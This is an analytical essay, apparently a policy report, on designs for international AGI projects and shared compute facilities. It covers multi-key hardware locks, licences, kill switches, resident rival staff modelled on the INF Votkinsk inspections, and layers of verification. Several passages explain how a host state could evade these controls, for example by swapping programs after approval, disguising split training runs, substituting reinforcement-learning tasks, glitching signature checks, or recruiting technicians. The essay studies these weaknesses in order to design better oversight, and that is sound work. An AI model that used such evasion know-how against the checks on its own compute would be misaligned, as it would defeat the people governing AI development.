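Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a similar coalition with tighter limits on its strongest member. The coalition is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

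Under this "Intelsat for AGI", founding members would invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share a reserved 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. The project would contract one or more companies to develop AGI but own the resulting models. Half its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The US could decide most matters with its own votes, but leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

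This comes much closer to joint control than Belfield's partnership does. Washington might be able to start a run that others disliked, but if the switches worked, it could not count on finishing it. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, so that none of them could take a finished model and use it alone.

Members would agree to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and they showed that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Non-members that accepted the same limit would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI-related goods.

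Yet the project would train larger models sooner, with runs perhaps three or ten times bigger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase brings a model forward by about eighteen months. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development. The purpose is to get far enough ahead that the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. The pause would be voluntary and would come just when the project had the most to gain by continuing. The note is explicitly a work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

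### Pooling inference as well as training

Most of these designs focus on training because it produces new models. A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would also bring most of the chips used for inference under joint control.

The IOCCR would gather both kinds of computing in a few monitored places, starting with the largest existing training centres and perhaps merging them later. It would track chips from the factory to approved sites. Only facilities it supervised could do AI research above a compute threshold, which would fall as better algorithms made each chip more useful. The proposal covers control of the chips in more detail than their ownership.

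Members could use the organisation's models for approved purposes on chips it monitored, and would share knowledge of the technologies the models developed. The organisation itself could use its most advanced AI only for limited tasks, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A member that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to some of its compute. Members could shut chips down themselves in case someone captured the organisation, and a large enough minority could also force a pause. As conditions became more stable, states would gradually regain control of more inference compute.

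The argument for going this far directly challenges the proposal for a joint US-China laboratory, because countries that share a model and no longer race to build it could still race to use it. Suppose two countries have the same model and the same number of chips. The one that lets AI run more of its factories, laboratories and ministries, with fewer people checking the decisions, may grow faster. It could also move those AI systems from civilian to military work without the long retraining that human workers would need. The more cautious country would then have reason to remove its own checks.

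How serious this second race would be depends on how much human supervision slows members down, which nobody can yet measure for systems of that kind. Preventing careless use would also be demanding, because the IOCCR would have to judge what members were doing with their AI and whether they were supervising it properly. This would involve much more than counting chips, since the IOCCR would need to examine the commercial and military secrets that already make states reluctant to accept inspectors.

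The IOCCR would also use quotas to bring each country's share of computing closer to its population and needs. A quota based on population alone would give the United States about 4% of the total, compared with the roughly 75% its firms controlled in 2025. A real quota would be a compromise, but the gap between those figures suggests how difficult the negotiation would be.

States would accept a training-only facility far more readily. Hospitals and banks could keep running AI at home, armed forces could keep their requests secret, and states would need to share only their largest clusters. But the chips left at home could also train models. If a joint facility took one-fifth of the 20.2 million frontier chips mentioned earlier, and the United States kept three-quarters of the rest, the United States would still have about 12 million. If each were as fast as an H100, a tenth of them working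 together could reach Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 24 days.

Pooling only training therefore binds a state only if something else stops it from training models on its inference chips. Inspectors or limits built into the chips and the links between them could do this, but the arrangement would then depend on those measures as much as on the joint facility.

### Training that consists largely of inference

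Even a perfect barrier between training chips and inference chips would leave a problem, because a large part of modern training is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and on the chips it looks much like answering customers.

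By a common rule of thumb, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per weight in the model, and training on that token takes about six. If the developer trains the model on everything it writes, inference, which is the writing, accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains it on only one attempt in ten, training averages 0.6 operations per weight for each token written, and inference accounts for 77% of the total.

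A state could therefore have its model write the attempts in a national data centre and bring only the best ones to the joint facility for training. In the second case, a facility that counted only its own operations would record less than a quarter of the real total, so its members might approve a run that they believed was much smaller than it was.

The agreement could count inference that feeds a training run towards the limit. But this inference would be hard to identify, because a state can store millions of answers generated for ordinary purposes and decide a year later to train on them. The consultants of 1946 faced much the same problem with uranium, since material produced for peaceful uses could later be diverted to weapons.

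Slow links between small groups of chips would obstruct ordinary training, but they are much less of an obstacle here, because separate groups can write their attempts independently and send out only text. Each group does need a copy of the model, so the proposals that let weights leave the facility are the most exposed. These are Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, if each country receives its own version to run, and Belfield's partnership, if it supplies weights to licensed organisations. MAGIC would keep its advanced models inside, and Intelsat for AGI could do the same unless its members voted to release them. A state could still use a weaker model at home to write training material, but it would gain less.

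Joint control over updating a model's weights would still have some value. If national chips really could not do this, a state could generate as much text as it liked but would need its partners' consent to train a large new model on it. But a fixed ration of training compute would not keep progress at a constant pace, because better training material prepared at home would make each approved hour more productive. States could also use finished models on national chips to search for better algorithms, with the same effect. Forethought's rule against outside models that can automate AI research is an attempt to address this, although the joint project would itself be building models with that ability.

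### The designs side by side

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, a rival could disable much of each country's computing, so the plan belongs in this comparison even though it pools neither training nor inference. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes each government regulating its own companies while the others verify what they do. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the chips added since it began, either with switches held by the rival or by attacking data centres built in third countries. The planners estimate that the monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

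Plan A also differs from MAGIC, which would keep dangerous methods secret so that nobody outside could use them. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, Plan A would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. This openness is meant to stop anyone from building up a hidden lead, but it would give more countries the knowledge they would need to develop frontier AI if the agreement failed.

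| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Workloads covered | Who receives the results | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | National owners | National companies, with foreign verification | AI work in declared data centres | Many companies and countries, through open research | The pace of progress, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
| **US-led allied project** | The partnership, which later sells used chips to licensed members | Contractors, under US security and leadership | The largest training runs | Members, through central access or licensed copies | Competition within the alliance, and rivals' ability to catch up |
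| **Intelsat for AGI** | The project, financed by its members | Contracted companies | The project's own AGI work; outside training above 10^27 FLOP needs approval | Investors and members, with a smaller share for cooperating non-members | Rival projects, and sole control by any one country |
| **Joint US-China laboratory** | Not settled; both governments fund it | A merged American and Chinese laboratory | Training of a shared base model; the two states divide inference compute | Both countries, each with its own version | The incentive to race, with no ceiling on development |
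| **MAGIC** | Not settled; member states fund it | The consortium's own staff | All advanced AI development, with a ban on outside training above 10^24 FLOP | All signatories, after safety checks | Development everywhere, including inside the laboratory |
| **IOCCR** | Not settled; the organisation controls access | The organisation, with states regaining some inference compute later | Frontier training and most large-scale inference | Members, for approved uses under quotas | Development, and unmonitored use of advanced AI |

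## Multi-key access: how one state is kept from running a workload alone

Any design that lets one member refuse a run needs a way to enforce that refusal on the chips. Under multi-key access, the chips will not run a workload until key holders from more than one state have approved it. Engineers have proposed most of the necessary parts, usually for national data centres, but nobody has assembled them into a working joint facility.

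### The path of one training run

Suppose a laboratory in one member state wants to use 20,000 of the facility's H100 chips for 15 days, a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Its proposal lists the program, the training data, any starting weights, the chips and the total compute. No key is needed at this stage, and a state can propose any workload.

Engineers from the other members then review the code and data. Without this step, a state could get its partners to sign a program that does something they never noticed. But Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that reviewing a workload before it runs cannot always show what it will do. If a workload always performs the same steps, its owner can list them in advance and reviewers can check the list. Many large models send each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content,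 so nobody can list the steps beforehand. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, also rules out any general method for predicting every program's behavior from its code alone. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much the theorem matters for AI workloads, which consist mostly of simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers.

After the review, the facility computes a hash of the approved package, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character of the package changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different package with the same hash. Each key holder signs the hash with a secret private key, and the lock holds the matching public keys, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The package must include the data, the starting weights and the limits on chips and time. If the hash covered only the program, a state could get approval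 for harmless data and then train on something else.

Petrie and Aarne give a short program that counts valid signatures from different authorised signers and opens the lock when there are at least *k* out of a possible *n*. The members would negotiate the value of *k*. Their program approves changes to the rules built into a chip, but the same test would work for approving a single workload. The list of authorised signers needs as much protection as the signatures do, since a state that could edit the list by itself could replace its partner's key with a second one of its own.

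When the package reaches the machines, the lock computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. If an ordinary server belonging to the host state makes this comparison, the host can program it to report a match. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that could run only code both sides had approved, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Petrie and Aarne add that such an environment can prove what ran inside it but does not stop the owner from running something else outside it. The environment therefore works as a lock only if the chips cannot run code outside it.

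At power-up, the operators switch the chips off and on to clear their memory. The chips then need approval before they can work together. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's design, a small processor beside each chip requests approval to send data to specific other chips. It receives a certificate and those chips' public keys, then encrypts everything it sends so that other chips cannot read it. A state without this approval could still compute on separate chips, but it could not join them into a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between neighbouring H100s would take about 3% of the chips' computing power.

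During a run, the chips need a new licence at regular intervals. The licences can be sent through a data diode, a connection that carries data in only one direction, so that renewing them does not create a way for data to leave. When the run ends, the weights and other results stay in encrypted storage until the key holders approve their release, so a state that helped train the model cannot take it home without that approval.

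### Start, continue, stop and release

A start key controls only the beginning of a run, so its holders cannot use it to withdraw their consent later. This may be enough for a job that takes an hour, but over several months a government may change, or its partners may learn something alarming about the model. The program can also change what it does. In reinforcement learning, for example, it may fetch new tasks throughout the run, and on day ten it may be training on material that did not exist when the key holders signed.

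With a continue key, the chips stop unless the key holders renew the licence. The encrypted "continue" messages in Plan A work this way. With a stop key, the run continues until a stop command from an objecting state arrives. If the host cuts the cable to the outside world, a stop key no longer works, but a continue key still halts the run when the licence expires. The continue key is therefore much safer against a hostile host, but a broken connection can stop everyone's legitimate work. A key holder could also threaten to withhold renewal just before a run finishes.

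States could also abuse stop keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out through verification equipment. That would protect a state from arbitrary shutdowns, but it would also prevent one state from stopping a dangerous run by itself.

A release key controls whether weights, outputs or research results leave the facility. It is useful if the members are willing to train a model before deciding what to do with it. But it does not stop them from training the model, so it cannot prevent a breach if the agreement forbids certain capabilities. The finished weights also become a target for theft.

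Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require approval before training, three include licences that chips need to keep working, and four include kill switches, but none has all three. Most of the proposals rely on inspectors at national sites, who could make up for some of the missing controls. A joint facility meant to prevent a breach, however, would need at least a start key and a continue key.

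The longer a licence lasts, the more computation a state can run after its partners change their minds. Petrie and Aarne use three months as an example. In that time, a hall with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly a third of the highest ceiling in the proposals and 300 times MIRI's limit of 10^24. A one-day licence would allow about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the hall within MIRI's limit, the key holders would have to renew the licence more often than every seven hours. Officials could hardly meet that often, so each state would presumably use an automatic signing machine that its officials could switch off.

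The lock also needs a clock the host cannot turn back. The lock could count the chip's working cycles instead of hours, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might then leave chips idle and save their allowance for a secret run.

Renewal also has to require consent from more than one state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers letting some of the key holders extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough, a state could sign a stricter set of rules with everyone else, then secretly extend the old set for some of its own chips, which could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest a possible remedy, a signing device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. Secretly extending old rules would be harder in a shared hall,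 where every member could check which version each chip had loaded, but a one-signature renewal would still let a state prolong its own run.

### Where the lock can sit

| Place | What the lock controls | How a state in control of the building could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doors and racks** | Who can touch, add or remove hardware | Force the door, or submit a job over the network |
| **Power supply** | Whether the hall runs at all | Connect another supply |
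| **Network** | How many chips can work together | Lay new cables, unless the chips encrypt their traffic |
| **Job scheduler** | Which program runs on which chips | Use an administrator's password, or start the machines with other software |
| **Chip** | Whether a chip computes, and with which others | Defeat its physical protection, or find a flaw in its design |

Locked doors make the other locks harder to tamper with but do little to control a run that has already started. They may even protect the run, because a state that wants to unplug the machines cannot get in without its partner's key.

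Control over the power supply is the simplest lock, because a state can cut electricity to a workload without understanding it. A hall with 100,000 H100s needs about 125 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to replace at short notice. A host that had planned ahead could have a second grid connection ready, so the other members would have to know about every cable that enters the site. If the switch controls the whole hall, a state that objects to one workload also has to stop all the others, including its own.

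The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, is much more precise and takes little work to change. It can allow one run on certain chips and refuse another, but whoever administers the machines can usually replace it. A scheduler lock would help among allies who mainly want to prevent mistakes, but would hardly restrain a rival with its own engineers in the building.

A network lock can keep groups of chips from training together, and devices on the cables can record what passes between them. Baker and colleagues propose such "network taps", which both sides would inspect before installation, to check the traffic against the declared workload. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would require new hardware next to the chips. A tap by itself only reveals a breach, so it must be connected to the power supply or the licence system to stop one.

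A lock built into the chip would be the hardest kind to bypass, but also the hardest to build. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. It would sit inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds by disabling the chip. States could configure these devices to require several governments' approval for a large new training run. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, because all data to and from the wider cluster passes through the card and engineers can replace it without redesigning the chip.

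The enclosure could surround a chip, a server, a rack or the whole data centre. A bigger enclosure is quicker to design, but an intruder who gets through it reaches more chips, and technicians have to open it more often for repairs.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a dedicated project could deploy such devices in two to four years if they fitted easily into existing systems. If chipmakers had to build the devices into their chips, locked chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unlocked ones in frontier development. A joint facility could start sooner because it would only need to equip its own chips, but this would not restrict chips outside the facility.

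Aarne and Petrie think that a shared international project would not directly need this hardware. They designed it to let states prove things to each other without revealing secrets, and partners in a joint project can look for themselves. They would use it to check computing outside the project and to control where the finished models run. Their reasoning is convincing as long as the partners remain in the building. But if the host expelled everyone else, a lock inside the chips would still work, whereas a scheduler or a shared door would not. That seems a good enough reason to pay for the hardware in a facility meant to bind rivals.

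### Approval for run A, an attempt at run B

Suppose run A, the 15-day run described earlier, would train a model to answer medical questions, and the host has all the approvals for it. The host secretly wants to do run B, which would train a model to do AI research and would need 10^27 FLOP.

The host might first load run B's program with run A's signatures. The lock computes a hash of the package and blocks the run because the hash does not match the signed one.

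The host could also load run A properly and swap the program once the chips are running. A hash check at loading would miss this, so the lock has to keep checking during the run. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the machines report each operation they perform, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample. If the host reports run B's operations, they do not match the approved workload, and if it reports run A's operations while performing run B's, the repeated calculations give different answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it used that power to recheck one operation in 192 at random, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false reports.

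A facility without such processors could record its traffic instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The operator must later show, on request, that its declared workloads match this record. The host would have trouble showing that run A had produced run B's traffic. But this check would expose the swap only afterwards, so it cannot replace a continue key.

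The host also has too few chips. Run B would take about four years on the 20,000 chips that run A may use, and encryption stops the host from adding the other 80,000 in the hall. Even if the host trained run B undetected for 15 days, it would complete only 1% of the training before run A's licence ran out.

A state might therefore split run B into a series of runs that look separate, feeding the weights from each into the next disguised as data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have the lock keep a running total of the computing behind every piece of data. Large amounts of outside data would need either an audited explanation or a long delay before use. In their example, the chips halt at 10^26 FLOP and new data must wait three months, so a state would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting.

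The host's most promising way to evade the controls is to use the program approved for run A on different tasks. If the key holders signed a fixed dataset, the hash would reveal the change. But if run A uses reinforcement learning with tasks that arrive during training, the host could replace medical questions with AI research problems, and the program, chips, running time and arithmetic would all look right. Reviewers would have to sample the incoming tasks or test the model before releasing it, and a well-chosen set of tasks might get past them. Even then, the host could use only the computing power approved for run A. The key holders could prevent most such substitutions by refusing any run that accepts unlisted data, but that would also rule out much of modern training.

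### What the keys depend on

Requiring signatures doesn't work if someone can disable the part that checks them. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that it accepts a false one. Designers can defend against this, for instance by repeating the check, but Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat even the best protective enclosures available today. They do not know what that would cost per chip.

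The amount of work needed to unlock each chip matters a great deal. If a team of technicians needs a day to unlock one chip, a hundred teams would need 200 days to unlock 20,000, and the other members would have time to notice and respond. But if the host found a flaw in software that all the chips shared, it might unlock them all in an afternoon.

A state that knew of a secret flaw could also use its continue key against the states that had kept the agreement. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might learn to bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuse to renew everyone else's licences, leaving it the only state still computing. They think this possibility alone might lead important states to reject such locks. Members of a joint facility would lose less if they kept other chips outside it, but those chips would also make the agreement easier to break.

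The members must also trust whoever designed the hardware. Nvidia, a US company, makes the chips in these examples, and China would have reason to fear that a hidden command could unlock them for Washington or shut them down. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of locks built into chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the chip whenever the two disagree. Neither bloc could then use a back door in its own processor to approve a run alone, but either could stop the chip by making its processor disagree. The two processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted, or one enclosure inside another.

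Inspecting a sample of the hardware would help. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. They would almost certainly find one if 10,000 were compromised, but would have less than a 10% chance if only 100 were. Sampling therefore protects well against a large secret training run, which needs thousands of compromised chips, but poorly against theft of a model, which might need only one.

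The host has an advantage because it holds the building. It can bring in tools and spare parts, control the electricity and work on a lock for months. Its partners' private keys may be safe in their own capitals, but they give no protection once the host has replaced the hardware that checks for them. Unless the chips destroy themselves or someone disables them first, the locks only delay the host. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, early versions of such protection are likely to need occasional physical inspection, because nobody could justify trusting it completely while it is untested. If a host could rebuild the locks between inspections, the other members would need people on site all the time.

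## Rival staff in the same building

Under mutual presence, staff from rival states are in the facility around the clock, so the host is never alone with the locked chips. In the earlier example, a hundred teams that each needed a day to unlock a chip could have unlocked 9,000 in the 90 days between quarterly inspections. Foreign engineers who walked past the racks every day would probably notice on the first morning that someone was taking servers apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring.

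Resident staff can also watch builders and repairers at work. A second power cable is easier to hide in an unfinished wall than in a finished one, and a technician replacing a failed network card could install one with an altered lock. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites against their plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres.

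Resident staff are also hard to remove quietly. A host can keep out a visiting inspector and blame a visa problem, but if it sends home everyone who works at the site, their governments will know within hours that something is wrong. The warning is useful only if those governments can act before the host gets the chips working for itself, which depends on the locks and on who can disable the site.

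Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite a civilian precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors and the plants are under the same government. The closest precedent involving rivals comes from two missile factories.

### Votkinsk and Magna

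The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. In July 1988 an American team went to a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and a Soviet team went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

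The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, the United States had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a banned Pershing II missile. Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape measure and a rod, as the Federation of American Scientists describes.

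Votkinsk was a harder case because the plant still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The second stages differed by only 20 centimetres (3.07 metres for the SS-25 and 2.87 for the SS-20). Each missile left the plant in a canister inside a railcar, so the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage through the walls. They could also choose eight missiles a year and look inside the open canister.

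Each shift had four people, who worked in pairs, and Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, inspectors made two originals of every report, one for each side. The traffic gates, cameras and infrared sensors were in use by June 1989, but CargoScan was not ready until January 1990, and even then Soviet officials had not agreed to its use.

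On 1 March 1990 a missile left the plant by rail, and the Soviet side refused to let CargoScan image it. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that Soviet officials worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. The two sides watched over the railcar together for eight days. On 9 March the Americans had the canister opened and saw what appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviet side then took the missile away without a scan. Two more missiles left unscanned that day, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

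Permanent presence worked well for detection here. Washington learned at once about each missile that left without a scan, and its inspectors had a second way to check the first of those missiles. But they had no power to stop a railcar. Staff who hold one of the keys to a data hall could do more than take photographs and report.

Russia withdrew its team from Magna in May 2001, when the INF inspections ended. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range missiles, but Russia did not use its own right to monitor a US plant, as the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports. START expired in December 2009, and the Americans went home after more than two decades. By then, Russia was insisting that a new treaty must not put foreign monitors on its territory, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators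 Press On*. NTI's *New START Treaty* confirms that New START, which replaced START, had no continuous monitoring of missile plants.

The monitoring at Votkinsk ended on schedule, with no breach and no expulsion. A joint facility could likewise lose its foreign staff when its treaty expired, while the chips stayed in the building. Governments that count on the expulsion of staff as a warning would also need a rule for what happens to the chips when the agreement expires.

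### A day in the data hall

The INF experience shows that rivals can live beside each other's most secret factories for years, provided they write down the procedures. That took them about eighteen months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a memorandum of December 1989 covered almost every part of the work, from perimeter patrols to staff rotation.

INF inspectors could do their job by watching the factory gate, without seeing the production line, because a missile is many metres long and leaves by road or rail. Staff at a joint data centre, however, need to work among the machines, because the product of a training run can leave through a cable or in somebody's pocket, and a forbidden workload may never produce anything that leaves the site.

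The working day below is invented but draws on practice under the INF Treaty and on work by Baker and colleagues. An American and a Chinese technician have to replace a failed network card in a hall that holds 100,000 H100 chips in 12,500 servers.

When a rack needs repair, one staff member from each state goes in, and both leave their phones outside. The door opens only when both present a pass, and the rack has two locks, one for each state. Cameras in tamper-evident cases record the repair, and engineers from both sides check the cameras regularly.

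The new card comes from a store that both states have sealed. When the shipment arrived, engineers from each side scanned the cards, took apart a random sample, and put the rest in numbered bags. Such checks have a precedent, since US officials inspected the Soviet team's prefabricated monitoring buildings at the airport before letting them go to Magna. The technicians draw a bag at random so that neither can choose which server gets a doctored card. They fit the card, sign two copies of the record, and drop the old card into a sealed bin for shredding, because its memory may still hold data.

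Guards from both states search departing technicians for storage devices. Baker and colleagues propose a similar exit check for mutually trusted data centres, where one side would run the machines and the other would control what leaves the room.

Each state also has its own room, where its staff can keep their signing keys and talk to their capital in private. Because such a room is an obvious place to hide equipment, both sides would search it before handing it over, keep the cluster's cables out of it, and give it only enough electricity for a few desks, with a meter outside the room.

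Running the hall would probably take a few hundred people, a small expense compared with the billions of dollars its chips cost. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this record to estimate one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the hall would have 48 failures a day. If each took a pair of technicians two hours to fix, four pairs would be at work at any time, and each state would need about 17 technicians on a 40-hour week. Some failures need only a restart, but guards, system administrators and interpreters would add to the total.

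### Finding out what the chips compute

Technicians can confirm that nobody has opened a server, but they can't see what it is calculating. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for checking this, three that use instruments and three that use people. Each layer could eventually show on its own whether a state was keeping to the rules.

The instruments are security features inside the chips, the network taps described earlier, and sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity. A chip's security features could sign a certificate listing the code and data the chip used.

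Power readings help staff check the operator's declarations about its work. If the operator declares that 90,000 of the chips are busy and the rest are off, the hall should draw about 112 megawatts before cooling, at the power use assumed earlier. A reading of 125 megawatts would mean that someone is probably using the other 10,000 chips. But workloads vary in how much power they need. If the expected figure could be wrong by 5%, a state could run about 4,500 more chips than declared without the reading looking suspicious. In a year, those chips could perform nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 50 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 but only about 6% of a ceiling of 10^27. Baker and colleagues likewise expect such sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. Putting a sensor on every chip instead of every rack would reduce the error but cost more.

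Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could tell one kind of workload from another by power readings alone if a state were trying to disguise it. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could then record what a known workload looks like. A joint facility has an advantage over a national one because its engineers have already reviewed the signed package, so they can run part of it under observation, record that run, and compare the full run with the recording.

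Staff can also re-run random samples of the declared work on separate chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much the hall has computed. But the same program can give slightly different results each time, which can hide cheating. This problem is getting smaller. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described software that makes the results of a large commercial model exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might also fake results it never computed, so re-running needs further tests to catch this.

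The three layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Someone who wants to report a violation needs a safe way to reach the other side, and Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers. Staff at a joint facility would have plenty of opportunities to talk during shared meals and shifts, although the host's security service would presumably be watching.

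| Layer | What it can reveal | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Which code and data a chip used | Chipmakers already offer versions, but Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's related technologies |
| **Network taps** | Whether traffic matches the declared work | A detailed design existed in June 2026, but nobody had yet validated it on real equipment |
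| **Power and other sensors, with re-running** | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that important parts of the analysis were unsolved; exact re-running has improved since |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Breaches that staff know about | Ready to set up, with uncertain effectiveness |
| **Interviews** | Contradictions between staff accounts | Established in other fields, but prepared liars may pass |
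| **National intelligence** | Plans and activities that a state conceals | Already in use, though other states cannot easily check the findings |

The table gives little support for relying on instruments alone. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods in their catalogue needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems they identified had received little or no work by early 2025. Progress since then has been uneven. The network-tap design from June 2026 needs no processor that both sides trust, because passive splitters in the optical cables let each side check the other's devices. Its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. But their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits.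 Faster hardware already exists for parts of the job, so closing this gap looks like an engineering task rather than something impossible in principle.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. At a joint facility, staff and instruments also depend on each other. The tap design works only if every cable out of the cluster passes through a tap, and it relies on physical monitoring of the site to ensure this. Resident staff can look for untapped cables, but they need the taps to find out what passes through the others.

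### Spies, recruits and speed

In nuclear arms control, hosts limit spying by escorting inspectors continuously. At Votkinsk, they also restricted the Americans' movements. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, wrote in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, and often did not get it. Such rules are much less practical for a technician who may have to open any of 12,500 servers than for inspectors who watch a gate. Encryption and separate rooms can protect secrets that the staff never need to handle, but a state should assume that its rival's staff will see the rest and may remember it when they go home.

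Paired access also offers less protection if the host itself wants to cheat, because the host's technician will cooperate and the guest's technician will be the only honest witness. Suppose the guest state has 200 technicians at the site and the host has bribed or threatened two of them. If the facility assigns technicians to repairs at random, one repair in a hundred will have no honest witness. At 48 repairs a day, that is about 175 a year. If the host altered one eight-chip server each time, it would control about 1,400 chips after a year. This is far short of the 20,000 chips in run A, the medical training run described earlier, but many more than the host would need to steal a model.

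Sending two guest technicians to every repair would help a great deal, because both would be recruits in only about one repair in 20,000, or less than once a year. The guest state would need to supply twice as many technicians for repairs. The calculation also assumes that nobody can tamper with the rota.

People who live at a remote site for months also form ties. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that at least half a dozen marriages came out of Votkinsk, where the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women as interpreters and most of the American inspectors were men. A marriage isn't evidence of spying, but the host country's security service could threaten the spouse's family there. Short tours would reduce the risk. For the first 16 months, two American commanders took turns at Votkinsk every three to four weeks, whereas Sanders was about to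 spend her second Christmas there. But technicians who leave after a month may not know the machines well enough to recognise a subtle change. Friendly relations can also be useful. During the CargoScan dispute, Lifflander writes, the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor while the two sides threw a football around.

A large violation would be hard to confine to a few recruits as long as it took many people to carry out. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They expect such numbers to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could be interviewed or might report a violation.

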